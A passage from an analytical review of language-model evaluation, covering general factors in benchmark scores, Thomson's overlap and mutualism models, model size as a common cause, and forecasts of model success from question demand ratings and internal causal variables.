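Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to look for as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. A search for single neurons would have missed this remaining information. Hu and colleagues also separate three questions that a single experiment can conflate: whether the model uses the information, what a part does with it, and how the parts' roles fit together. A null result on one question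 leaves the others open.

One response is that none of this matters if the explanation is useful. Méloux and colleagues allow that many explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical test supports a wider conclusion only if researchers can rule out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. This is the same dispute as the one between the predictive and causal views, but about mechanisms instead of test scores.

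### When repeated failure counts

Several failed searches can together give stronger evidence against a mechanism than any one of them alone. Suppose researchers look for a carrying mechanism using three methods with detection rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and all three fail. If the methods miss things independently and give no false alarms, the chance that all three would miss a real mechanism is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105. If the probability that the mechanism exists was 0.5 before the searches, it falls to about 0.095, nearly as low as after one failure by a method with a 90% detection rate.

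Mueller and colleagues found some evidence that methods are improving. They compared many methods on the same tasks and models, and took the clear differences between them as a sign of real progress. The best method for locating a particular variable inside a model was one that researchers train to look for that variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw neurons. Failing to find a carry with the trained method would therefore be better evidence that none exists than failing to notice one in an autoencoder's dictionary.

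The assumption that the methods fail independently is harder to defend. If all three search for a straight-line direction in the model's activity, but the model represents the carry as a position on a circle, they could all fail for the same reason. Three failures would then be little more evidence against a mechanism than one. Researchers could check whether the methods miss the same mechanisms by training a known carrying mechanism into a copy of the model and running the same searches on it.

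Someone who expects a mechanism can always reply that it exists but is spread over the whole network. That claim is nearly empty. Adding components to a circuit tends to raise its apparent sufficiency, and a "circuit" that includes the entire model has a sufficiency score of exactly 1, whatever the model does. Allowing very flexible ways of matching an algorithm to a network's activity doesn't help either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a suitable match always exists, and its experiments matched algorithms even to networks that couldn't do the task. By that standard, researchers could find column carrying in a model that gets every sum wrong, so finding it in a model that adds well wouldn't explain the model's success.

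If good and varied methods repeatedly failed to find a mechanism, that would therefore be a reason to give up the claim that a capability is a discrete part of a model. It would be weaker evidence against the causal view, which doesn't depend on that claim.

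## Whether correlated scores need a common cause

The causal view requires a real property that differs between models and causes the differences in their scores. Its defenders can look for evidence of this property in the scores as well as inside the models. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, even on subjects as different as law and grade-school arithmetic. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern among people in 1904 and attributed it to a single general intelligence. A single general ability behind all of a model's scores would be a good candidate for the property that the causal view requires.

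### The general factor in AI scores

Burnell and colleagues searched for such factors early on, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023). According to Kearns, they analysed 29 models with 410 million to 530 billion parameters, and the scores on any two tasks correlated 0.56 on average. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors weren't separate, since comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Comprehension also correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. The three-factor model fitted poorly by psychologists' usual standards, which they had expected with so few language models.

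Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They expected separate factors for abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They got one with a general factor that loaded on every test, plus a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81, and they reported that it explained 65.6% of the variance in test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement because they found little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

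More recent data look similar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They saw this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They also gave ten models three tests of their own, adapted from ones that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated 0.86 with their average scores on 11 benchmarks. But scores on one version, a set of picture puzzles, correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Because only ten models were tested, the true correlation for the puzzles could be as high as 0.6.

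The largest study, by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, covers more than 4,000 leaderboard entries and six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures and preferred one with a general factor and an additional factor for each benchmark. The evidence for that choice is mixed. A structure with six unrelated factors and no general one reproduced the correlations less well, but it predicted held-out answers equally well (0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Flexible structures also still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Many of the entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so they provide much less information than 4,000 independent models would.

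The number of factors researchers find also depends on the tests and on the rule for counting factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight skills from 60 models on 44 tasks. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that explained more variance than an average test, and checked that the factors together explained 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues used a stricter rule, parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data would. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the skills were uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them.

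### Whether the factor is weakening

To find out whether the general factor changes as developers build new kinds of models, Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, and some of his counts are wrong. He gives the coverage as 42%, but 246 of 546 possible scores is 45%. He also reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, which have only 15 pairs. Eight benchmarks would have 28 pairs, and he also gives the number of benchmarks as eight. The small sample matters more than these errors. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, and 22 had scores on four of them.

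In those 19 models, the first principal component, a weighted sum of the five scores, accounted for 90% of the variance. This is partly because newer models score higher on every benchmark. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each one. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the component still accounted for 77%, which leaves a lot for a common cause to explain.

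Krakauer's title refers to a rise to 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and a fall to 77% among those from the next six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising in different things. Each figure comes from seven models. The figure for models after September 2024 is lower still, at 64%, but it comes from four models on four benchmarks, and he concedes that he can't test it statistically. His test for a change over time gave a significant result, but it compares samples that mostly contain the same models, and he warns that it can't separate a trend from a change in structure. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups of seven. Models near the top of a scale have less room to differ, which alone could weaken the correlations.

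Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain on one dimension at the expense of another. After he removed the factor from the five-benchmark data, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all 10 was −0.24. But his method would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. The five loadings are nearly equal, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. Each model's remainders therefore add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires negative ones on others. If the scores contained only a general factor and independent noise, the remainders would correlate −1/4 on average, close to the −0.24 he found.

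Some pairs departed from that average. The remainders for MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science) correlated 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval (a programming test) correlated 0.53. Models may therefore share narrower abilities beneath the general factor, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Correlation from overlapping parts

Even if a much larger study established the general factor beyond doubt, it wouldn't show that one ability causes all the scores. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson explained why in 1916, in reply to Spearman.

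In a hypothetical case, success on tests depends on a very large number N of small elements, such as facts, partial rules and formatting habits. The elements are independent, so a model's strength on one doesn't predict its strength on the others. Each test draws on a random selection of elements, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths on them. For simplicity, strength on each element has a variance of 1 across models.

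A test that draws on a fraction p₁ of the elements then has scores with a variance of p₁N, and a test that draws on a fraction p₂ has a variance of p₂N. On average, the two selections have p₁p₂N elements in common. Only these make the scores vary together, so the covariance is p₁p₂N. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 elements and fractions of 0.6 and 0.3, the tests use 600 and 300 elements and have about 180 in common. The correlation is 180/√(600 × 300), or about 0.42.

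In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Since √(p₁p₂) is √p₁ × √p₂, Thomson's tests fit that model with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂, and the same holds for any number of tests. A third test that draws on half of the elements should correlate about 0.55 with the first test and 0.39 with the second. A researcher who fits one factor to these three correlations can calculate the squared loading of the first test as 0.42 × 0.55 / 0.39, or about 0.6. This is the share of the elements that the first test uses, but the researcher would report that general ability explains 60% of the test's variance.

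Any two of these tests do have causes in common, namely the elements they both use. But no single quantity lies behind all of them. If ten tests each draw on half of 1,000 elements, every pair correlates about 0.5, yet on average only one element belongs to all ten. (Real selections would overlap by more or less than the average, so the fit would be close rather than perfect.)

The higher the correlations, the larger the share of the elements each test must draw on for this explanation to work. The benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac used correlated 0.73 on average, so if the tests are alike in breadth, each would have to draw on about 73% of all the elements. That seems like a lot for a test of one subject, but language benchmarks have a good deal in common. A model has to understand the question, follow the instructions and give its answer in the expected form, whether the subject is chemistry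 or contract law.

### Abilities that help each other

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and strengthen each other as they develop. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier for a child, and reading enlarges the child's vocabulary.

A simplified version has two abilities, each of which ends up at its own starting limit K plus half of the other ability:

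x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂

x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁

If K₁ is 60 and K₂ is 30, the abilities settle at 100 and 80. Raising K₁ to 75 moves them to 120 and 90, so raising the limit on one ability improves both. Solving the equations gives x₁ as (4K₁ + 2K₂)/3 and x₂ as (2K₁ + 4K₂)/3. In a large group where the two limits are independent and have equal variance, the two abilities therefore correlate 0.8. A factor analysis would again find a strong general factor, although the group members differ only in two unrelated limits.

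A released language model has fixed weights, so its abilities can help each other grow only during training. Learning to program might make a model better at following mathematical arguments, for example, and learning mathematics might help it to program. Developers could test this by adding more code to the training data and checking whether mathematics scores rise, then doing the reverse. To distinguish mutualism from Thomson's overlap, they would also need to look at when the scores rise. Overlap predicts an immediate gain on any test that uses the elements the model has just learned, whereas mutualism predicts that the gain will grow as the model's programming ability helps it learn more mathematics.

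### Scores as effects and scores as ingredients

Thomson's model and mutualism both allow researchers to calculate a general factor, but they treat it as a summary. Psychologists mark this difference by calling some measures reflective and others formative. In a reflective measure, the attribute causes the scores, and in a formative measure, the scores make up the attribute. The equation for a formative measure runs the other way from the one-factor model:

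I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

The designer of the index I chooses its weights w. In a cost-of-living index, for example, rent and food prices needn't rise together for the index to be sound, and dropping rent would change what it measures. With a reflective measure, the scores should correlate, and dropping one of ten good tests only reduces precision somewhat.

Cheating shows why it matters whether a general ability causes the scores or their average only summarizes them. Suppose a developer trains a model on the leaked answers to one of five benchmarks, which raises its score there by 20 points and its average over the five by 4. The new average is a correct index of performance on those five benchmarks, but it is now misleading as a measure of a general ability behind the scores, because that ability hasn't changed.

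Hardy and colleagues diagram the usual ways of combining benchmark scores next to the matching latent variable models, and the arrows in each pair point in opposite directions. A leaderboard's overall average is formative, meaning that it is calculated from the scores, while their own general factor is reflective, meaning that it is modeled as a cause of the scores. Their estimates of the general factor also take account of who submitted a model and how it was trained. Rankings by the leaderboard average and by the general factor correlated 0.86, but only one model was in the top 1% of both. Krakauer's general factor is a weighted sum and therefore formative, although he describes it as general intelligence.

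Researchers can't use high correlations to determine whether a measure is reflective or an index. A reflective measure requires high correlations, but the parts of an index may happen to correlate too. A leaderboard average can therefore be a good index even if nobody ever finds a general ability, as long as people read it as an average.

### Model size as the common cause

Unlike psychologists, AI researchers have a candidate for the common cause, which is scale. Developers choose how many parameters a model has and how much computing power to use in training it, and larger models with more training do better on most tests. A leaderboard with a wide range of model sizes would show a general factor for that reason alone. Kearns suspects that this explains the dominant factors in the earlier studies.

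One can check by asking how far the correlations fall among models of the same size. If size explains a share s of the variance in each of two tests, and their correlation is r, the correlation that remains is

r′ = (r − s) / (1 − s)

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, identifying a shape from drawing code and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts. The formula gives the same drop if size explains about 31% of the variance in each task's scores, and Kearns's own estimates range from 12% to 52%. Size would have to explain 64% of the variance to account for the whole correlation.

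Most of the largest component also remained when Kearns controlled for size. Its share of the total variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

That doesn't rule out scale in a broader sense. Two models with 8 billion parameters each can differ fifteenfold in training text, and so about fifteenfold in training compute. Kearns had only the parameter counts, so some of the remaining 0.48 could come from training compute, better data, or the many entries that descend from the same base model.

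Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor closely tracked the logarithm of the parameter count, and the estimated slope hardly changed when they resampled the questions. Most of the factors specific to each benchmark had little relation to size. The main exception was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where larger models did better than their general factor would predict. Hardy and colleagues suggest that larger models gain knowledge on top of their general improvement.

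### What Kearns's model adds

Kearns calls his alternative the structured capabilities model. It treats size as a cause of capabilities, and capabilities as causes of scores:

θ_jk = w_k log(n_j) + u_jk

y_ij = Σ_k L_ik θ_jk + e_ij

Here θ_jk is model j's level of capability k, n_j is its number of parameters, and w_k is how strongly size affects that capability. Models of the same size can still differ because of u_jk. The second line extends the one-factor model to several capabilities. L_ik is the loading of task i on capability k, and e_ij is everything else that affects the score.

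Accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, starting near the guessing rate and flattening near 100%. Kearns therefore calculates the score y_ij by stretching both ends of the accuracy scale. Apart from constants, an accuracy of B on a task with a guessing rate of c becomes log((B − c)/(1 − B)). If each question has two options, c is 0.5, and accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% become −1.39, 0.41 and 1.39. On average, a percentage point between 80% and 90% therefore counts for slightly more than one between 60% and 80%.

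On the raw scores, an ordinary factor model without size produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. In the structured capabilities model, which has both size and the stretched scale, the largest factor had only 41%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory stand-in for size. To judge that, one needs to compare models that differ only in whether they include size. He fitted both to the stretched scores:

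| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (closer to 1 is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (closer to 0 is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR (closer to 0 is better) | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Shares of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor splits just as much when size is left out, so the change of scale must cause the split. Splitting a large factor doesn't remove the general tendency, because Kearns's factors can correlate with each other, and each of the three largest is clearly related to size.

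The measures of fit give mixed results on whether to include size. The first three, which compare the correlations that a statistical model implies with those in the data, got slightly worse when size was included. One possible reason is that Kearns lets size affect scores only through the capabilities, while it may also help with some tasks directly. The AIC, which favours statistical models that make the observed scores likely and have few parameters, improved. This improvement shows that knowing an AI model's size helps to account for its scores, but not that size is all the scores have in common. Kearns also says that his analysis can't establish causes.

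Kearns then tested whether capabilities estimated from some tasks predict scores on another. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, he estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to relate those capabilities to the omitted task, then predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. He did the same with observational scaling laws, which use weighted sums of scores instead of latent variables, and with parameter count alone.

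The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for observational scaling laws. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the advantage comes from one task, where the errors were 5.88 and 10.09. Without that task, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.99. A task-by-task comparison of the errors Kearns lists isn't significant either (p is about 0.18). The evidence doesn't show that his capabilities generalise better than the weighted sums.

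The result for parameter count alone is more telling. Its average error was 3.56, more than twice that of either other method. For a model of known size, scores on 18 tasks added a great deal to a forecast of the nineteenth. They should have added little if the tasks had nothing in common except an effect of size. Models of equal size must therefore differ in something that affects many tasks at once, though training compute could be part of it.

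### What to look for inside models

Kearns suggests that researchers could test causal claims by intervening on the circuits behind capabilities. The rival explanations predict different results for such experiments.

If one general ability causes the scores, changing that ability inside a model should change all the test scores in proportion to their loadings. Suppressing the shared workspace that Gurnee and colleagues described in Claude models, an obvious candidate for such an ability, hardly affected MMLU scores. Because MMLU had one of the highest loadings on Krakauer's general factor, the workspace looks like a poor match for that factor. However, the experiment tested changes within one model, while the factor describes differences between models.

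If Thomson's explanation is right, pairs of benchmarks that depend on more of the same parts of a model should have more highly correlated scores across models, and few parts should matter for every benchmark. Researchers could test this by finding which parts each benchmark depends on, counting how many each pair shares, and comparing those counts with the correlations. Nikankin and colleagues found a small example of partial overlap in arithmetic, where the four operations shared only some of their important neurons. They didn't examine whether operations that share more neurons also have more closely correlated scores.

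Model size could produce high correlations between tests that depend on different elements. Suppose that size accounts for only 1% of the variance in each element, and that each test score is the sum of 300 elements, with none in common between the two tests. If each element has a variance of 1, any two elements then have a correlation of 0.01. The covariance of the test scores is 300 × 300 × 0.01, or 900, and the variance of each score is 300 + 300 × 299 × 0.01, or 1,197. The correlation between the tests is therefore 900/1,197, or about 0.75, because the slight effect of size adds up over hundreds of elements while their independent differences largely cancel out. A researcher who examined the elements one at a time would hardly notice the effect of size.

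Developers could look for this by training models with the same design and data at several sizes, repeating each size with different random starting values. If scale is the only common cause, scores should rise together from one size to the next but be unrelated among models of the same size. The tests would then have a real common cause, as the causal view requires, but a test named after reasoning would mostly estimate model size, which the developer chose before training.

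## Whether scores or mechanisms better predict success under new conditions

A shop that knows a model's size and average score can guess how it will rank against other models, but not which of tomorrow's invoices it will get wrong. The causal view gives a reason to look inside the model to predict those errors, since whatever produces the totals today should still produce them when the invoices change. The predictive view allows a forecast based only on past answers, if that method has been accurate before. Researchers have tested both kinds of forecast under new conditions, but on different questions and against different alternative methods.

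### Forecasting from what a question demands

Kearns's held-out forecasts predicted a model's score on a whole task. An average score can't predict which questions a model will answer correctly, because it gives every question the same chance of success. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, scored 79.8% on the AIME. Used as a forecast, that score would give the easiest and hardest problems the same 79.8% chance of being solved.

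In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) forecast success separately for each question. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate, from 0 to 5 or more, how much a question demands of something, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. One rubric rates volume, because ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, though they need no better arithmetic. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

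Zhou and colleagues then trained a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest used these ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. It was trained on the model's record of right and wrong answers and used no information from inside the model.

The forecasts were judged by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Suppose a model gets two questions right, with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong, with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Using the model's average score as the forecast also gives 0.5, because every question gets the same forecast and AUROC counts each tie as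 half.

The table compares the demand ratings with two forecasters that used the question text. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| A language model trained to forecast from the question | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

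The trained language model did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks but worse on new material, where the summary of words became useless. Ratings on named demands carried over to new benchmarks better than features that nobody had tried to interpret, much as Cronbach and Meehl hoped constructs would. This is a problem for the view that prediction doesn't need constructs. But it doesn't support the claim that a forecaster has to know the mechanism, since none of the three methods used information about it.

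The success probabilities forecast from the ratings were also fairly close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, reports in *ADeLe*, its summary of the method, that the forecasts are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That accuracy is less impressive given that GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success for it would have been 71% accurate.

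The forecasts got worse for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the set correctly, which left few failures to learn from. Current models would presumably answer even more correctly, so forecasts of their failures based on the same questions would probably be less accurate.

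In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to explain why a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, although the makers of both benchmarks described them as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question rates 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, while many of the OlymMATH questions rate 4 or 5. The model's own levels were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning.

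They call such explanations causal, which seems too strong to me. A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time, so saying that the model failed because its level was too low means that it tends to fail on questions like this one. That is useful and identifies the kind of demand that causes trouble, but it is still a summary of behaviour, which MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable.

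### Changing the wording

Demand ratings describe what a question requires, but models can do much worse on a reworded question that requires exactly the same thing. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured this for Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They changed each of five tasks in two ways that left the correct procedure the same.

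When asked to complete a sentence with whichever of two names had appeared only once, the model was right 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 83% when the names of Chinese poets replaced common American names, and to 71% when a short story followed by a question replaced the sentence. Its accuracy at judging whether a price lay within a range fell from 96% to 80% when the question contained typing errors. On MMLU, its accuracy fell from 65% to 55% when every question had a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". The researchers left out questions whose correct answer was A.

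Accuracy fell by an average of 10 points across the ten changes. Huang and colleagues chose changes that lowered accuracy because they needed errors to forecast, so the average shows how much rewording can lower accuracy, not its usual effect. The size of the drop was also hard to predict. In one task, the model had to name a city's country. Starting the prompt with two worked examples from Vietnam lowered accuracy from 90% to 89%, while two from Suriname lowered it to 72%.

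A defender of the predictive view can respond by adding reworded questions to the test. Lee and colleagues mention a more systematic version called neighbourhood invariance, which estimates how well a model will generalise by measuring how stable its outputs are under small changes to its inputs. They report that it stayed reliable on unfamiliar data where other measures failed. However, someone must choose which changes to test, and few people would think to include Suriname.

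### Passing tests and getting code accepted

All the forecasts so far concern answers to other test questions. Software is one field where people can compare benchmark scores with results outside the benchmark, because AI systems now submit code to real projects, whose maintainers accept or reject it.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is built from past decisions of this kind. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how its makers built it. They collected pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that maintainers had merged and that resolved a reported issue. They kept those with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Software engineers then removed cases with vague descriptions or overly strict tests, which made up 68.3% of the cases they examined, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026). A model receives the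 issue and the old code, writes its own change, and succeeds if hidden tests pass.

*Autonomous Code Review* treats passing tests as an operational outcome, not a complete measure of whether the issue is resolved. A change can pass and still be unreadable or break something that no test covers. The paper also cites research in which a model's success depended materially on the software connecting it to the code.

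Maintainers' decisions to merge a pull request depend on more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' performance fixes, reviews earlier research on this. A 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests found that a contributor's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. A 2021 study found that maintainers merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people. Those bots were simpler than today's agents and did different jobs, so the 37% figure doesn't predict how often maintainers would merge a current model's pull requests.

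None of these figures gives the share of test-passing changes that maintainers would accept. Measuring that share would require maintainers to judge the same changes that the tests scored, preferably without knowing who wrote them. Even then, acceptance would be a doubtful criterion, because a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, cited in *Merged, Not Measured*, found that a merge was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

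Knowing the model's mechanisms wouldn't remove these difficulties. If maintainers distrust bots, two models that submit identical code, or one model that submits under two names, could have different acceptance rates, and nothing inside the models would explain the difference.

### Forecasting from causal variables

Huang and colleagues had a narrower aim, which was to tell which of the model's answers to the altered questions were right. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known mechanism. For the task with two names, earlier research suggested that the model works out whether the name it needs came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. Huang and colleagues found the part of the model's activity that carries this position, using a method trained on pairs of sentences that the model had completed correctly. To check an answer to a new sentence, they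 proceeded roughly like this:

1. They run the model on the new sentence, such as "Ines and Karl were working at the library. Karl decided to give a book to". Suppose it answers "Ines", the first name.
2. They copy the activity that carries the position.
3. They take a sentence that the model completes correctly, such as "Leo and Maya were working at the school. Leo decided to give a pen to". The answer here is "Maya", the second name.
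4. They run the model on this sentence with the copied activity inserted. If the activity really carries "first", the answer should change to "Leo".
5. They repeat this with other sentences. The share of answers that come out as expected is the score for the new one.

If nine out of ten answers are as expected, the score is 0.9, and the model probably reached "Ines" in its usual way. If only five are, the model may have reached it some other way, and Huang and colleagues would trust the answer less.

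They compared this with two older approaches. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own words. The other trains a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using model activity chosen without regard to its causal role. The table gives the newer method's AUROC in seven of the ten altered conditions, alongside the best result from either older approach.

| Task | Change | Best older approach | Counterfactual simulation |
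|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Which name doesn't recur? | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Which country is the city in? | Prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Which country is the city in? | Worked examples from one country | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.860 |
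| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered conditions. On the original wording, an older approach beat it on three of the five tasks. The causal variables therefore had an advantage mainly when conditions changed, as the causal view predicts.

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier baselines under altered conditions, but they don't say whether this means percentage points or a proportional increase. The older method with the highest average, confidence in the first few words of the answer, had an AUROC of about 0.72 over the ten conditions. A gain of 13.84% would raise that to about 0.86 if it means percentage points, or 0.82 if it is proportional. The size of the gain also depends on which older method is used for comparison. In the seven conditions above, the average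 lead over the best older method for each condition is 8 points. That comparison favours the older methods, since nobody would know beforehand which one to use.

The 13.84% also reflects two differences, because counterfactual simulation uses both a different part of the model's activity and a different procedure. A fairer test of the causal claim keeps the procedure the same. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the causal variables and on the activity at the last word of the prompt, a common choice. On MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal variables are at the last word, so the results hardly differ. On the other three tasks, the probes on causal variables averaged 0.81 under altered conditions, and those on the last word averaged 0.70. This seems to be the paper's best evidence that a variable's causal role itself improves forecasts.

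Some activity in the model's early layers strongly affected the answer but was a poor predictor of whether the answer was right, probably because the model computes it easily whether it answers correctly or not. For example, if a model always detects that two names are present, that detection can't be used to predict whether it will choose the right one.

Step 4 is also difficult because it needs an expected answer. Huang and colleagues allow the position to come from either the model's own answer or the new sentence. If it comes from the model's answer, the method will miss cases where the model computes the wrong position and then follows it consistently. If it comes from the sentence, whoever runs the method already knows the right answer and could compare it with the model's. This matters most for the tasks with names and prices, which show the largest gains, because a few lines of ordinary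 code would give the right answer. For the task of naming a city's country, the method has to work without such code.

Counterfactual simulation also can't be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong before it answers them, whereas demand ratings can. It works more like a check on each answer, and each check takes a lot of compute because the model has to be rerun many times.

### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

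*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann et al., 2025) forecasts how models behave on a kind of input they had never received. Li and colleagues trained 270 tiny Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. The models could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. Every training string either passed both rules, like "(())", or failed both, like "(((", so the two rules fit the training data equally well. They disagree only about strings like "))((", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Li and colleagues kept these strings for the final test.

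All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the new kind, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 judged the new strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a rule that would have failed on familiar strings. An evaluator who had only the scores on familiar strings could not have told these models apart.

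Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads. The string "())(" breaks this rule because closing brackets outnumber opening ones by the third position. Some heads, which Li and colleagues call hierarchical heads, reliably gave positions like this either more or less attention than all the others. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most new strings. However, 32% of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so checking for one would have missed them.

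A repeat of the experiment used 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. The training data again fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. This time, a head that attended to the main auxiliary was a weaker sign of which rule a model would follow. Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the main-auxiliary rule, but the reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so knowing that a model has the head improves a prediction only slightly.

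For the bracket models, Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other ways of forecasting, on models they had set aside. One used only facts about how they had built and trained each model, such as its number of layers. The other used five simple statistics about attention, such as its average position in the string, which have nothing specifically to do with nesting. The table gives the AUROC:

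| Forecast based on | Models with familiar settings | Models with a new combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, heads and training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For models built with familiar settings, the settings gave the best forecast of success, so there was no need to look inside the models. For new combinations of settings, that forecast was close to guessing, while the internal signs kept much of their predictive value. Yet the five statistics predicted success as well as the hierarchical heads did, without requiring any explanation of what the heads were doing.

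Li and colleagues tested whether the heads produce the nesting behaviour by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases the patterns. Models with heads that always attend to violations then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. But models with another kind of hierarchical head, which attends to violations only if the string ends on one, followed the rule more. Heads of this second kind were a sign that a model followed the rule, but they also worked against it, much as sweating is a sign of body heat but also reduces it.

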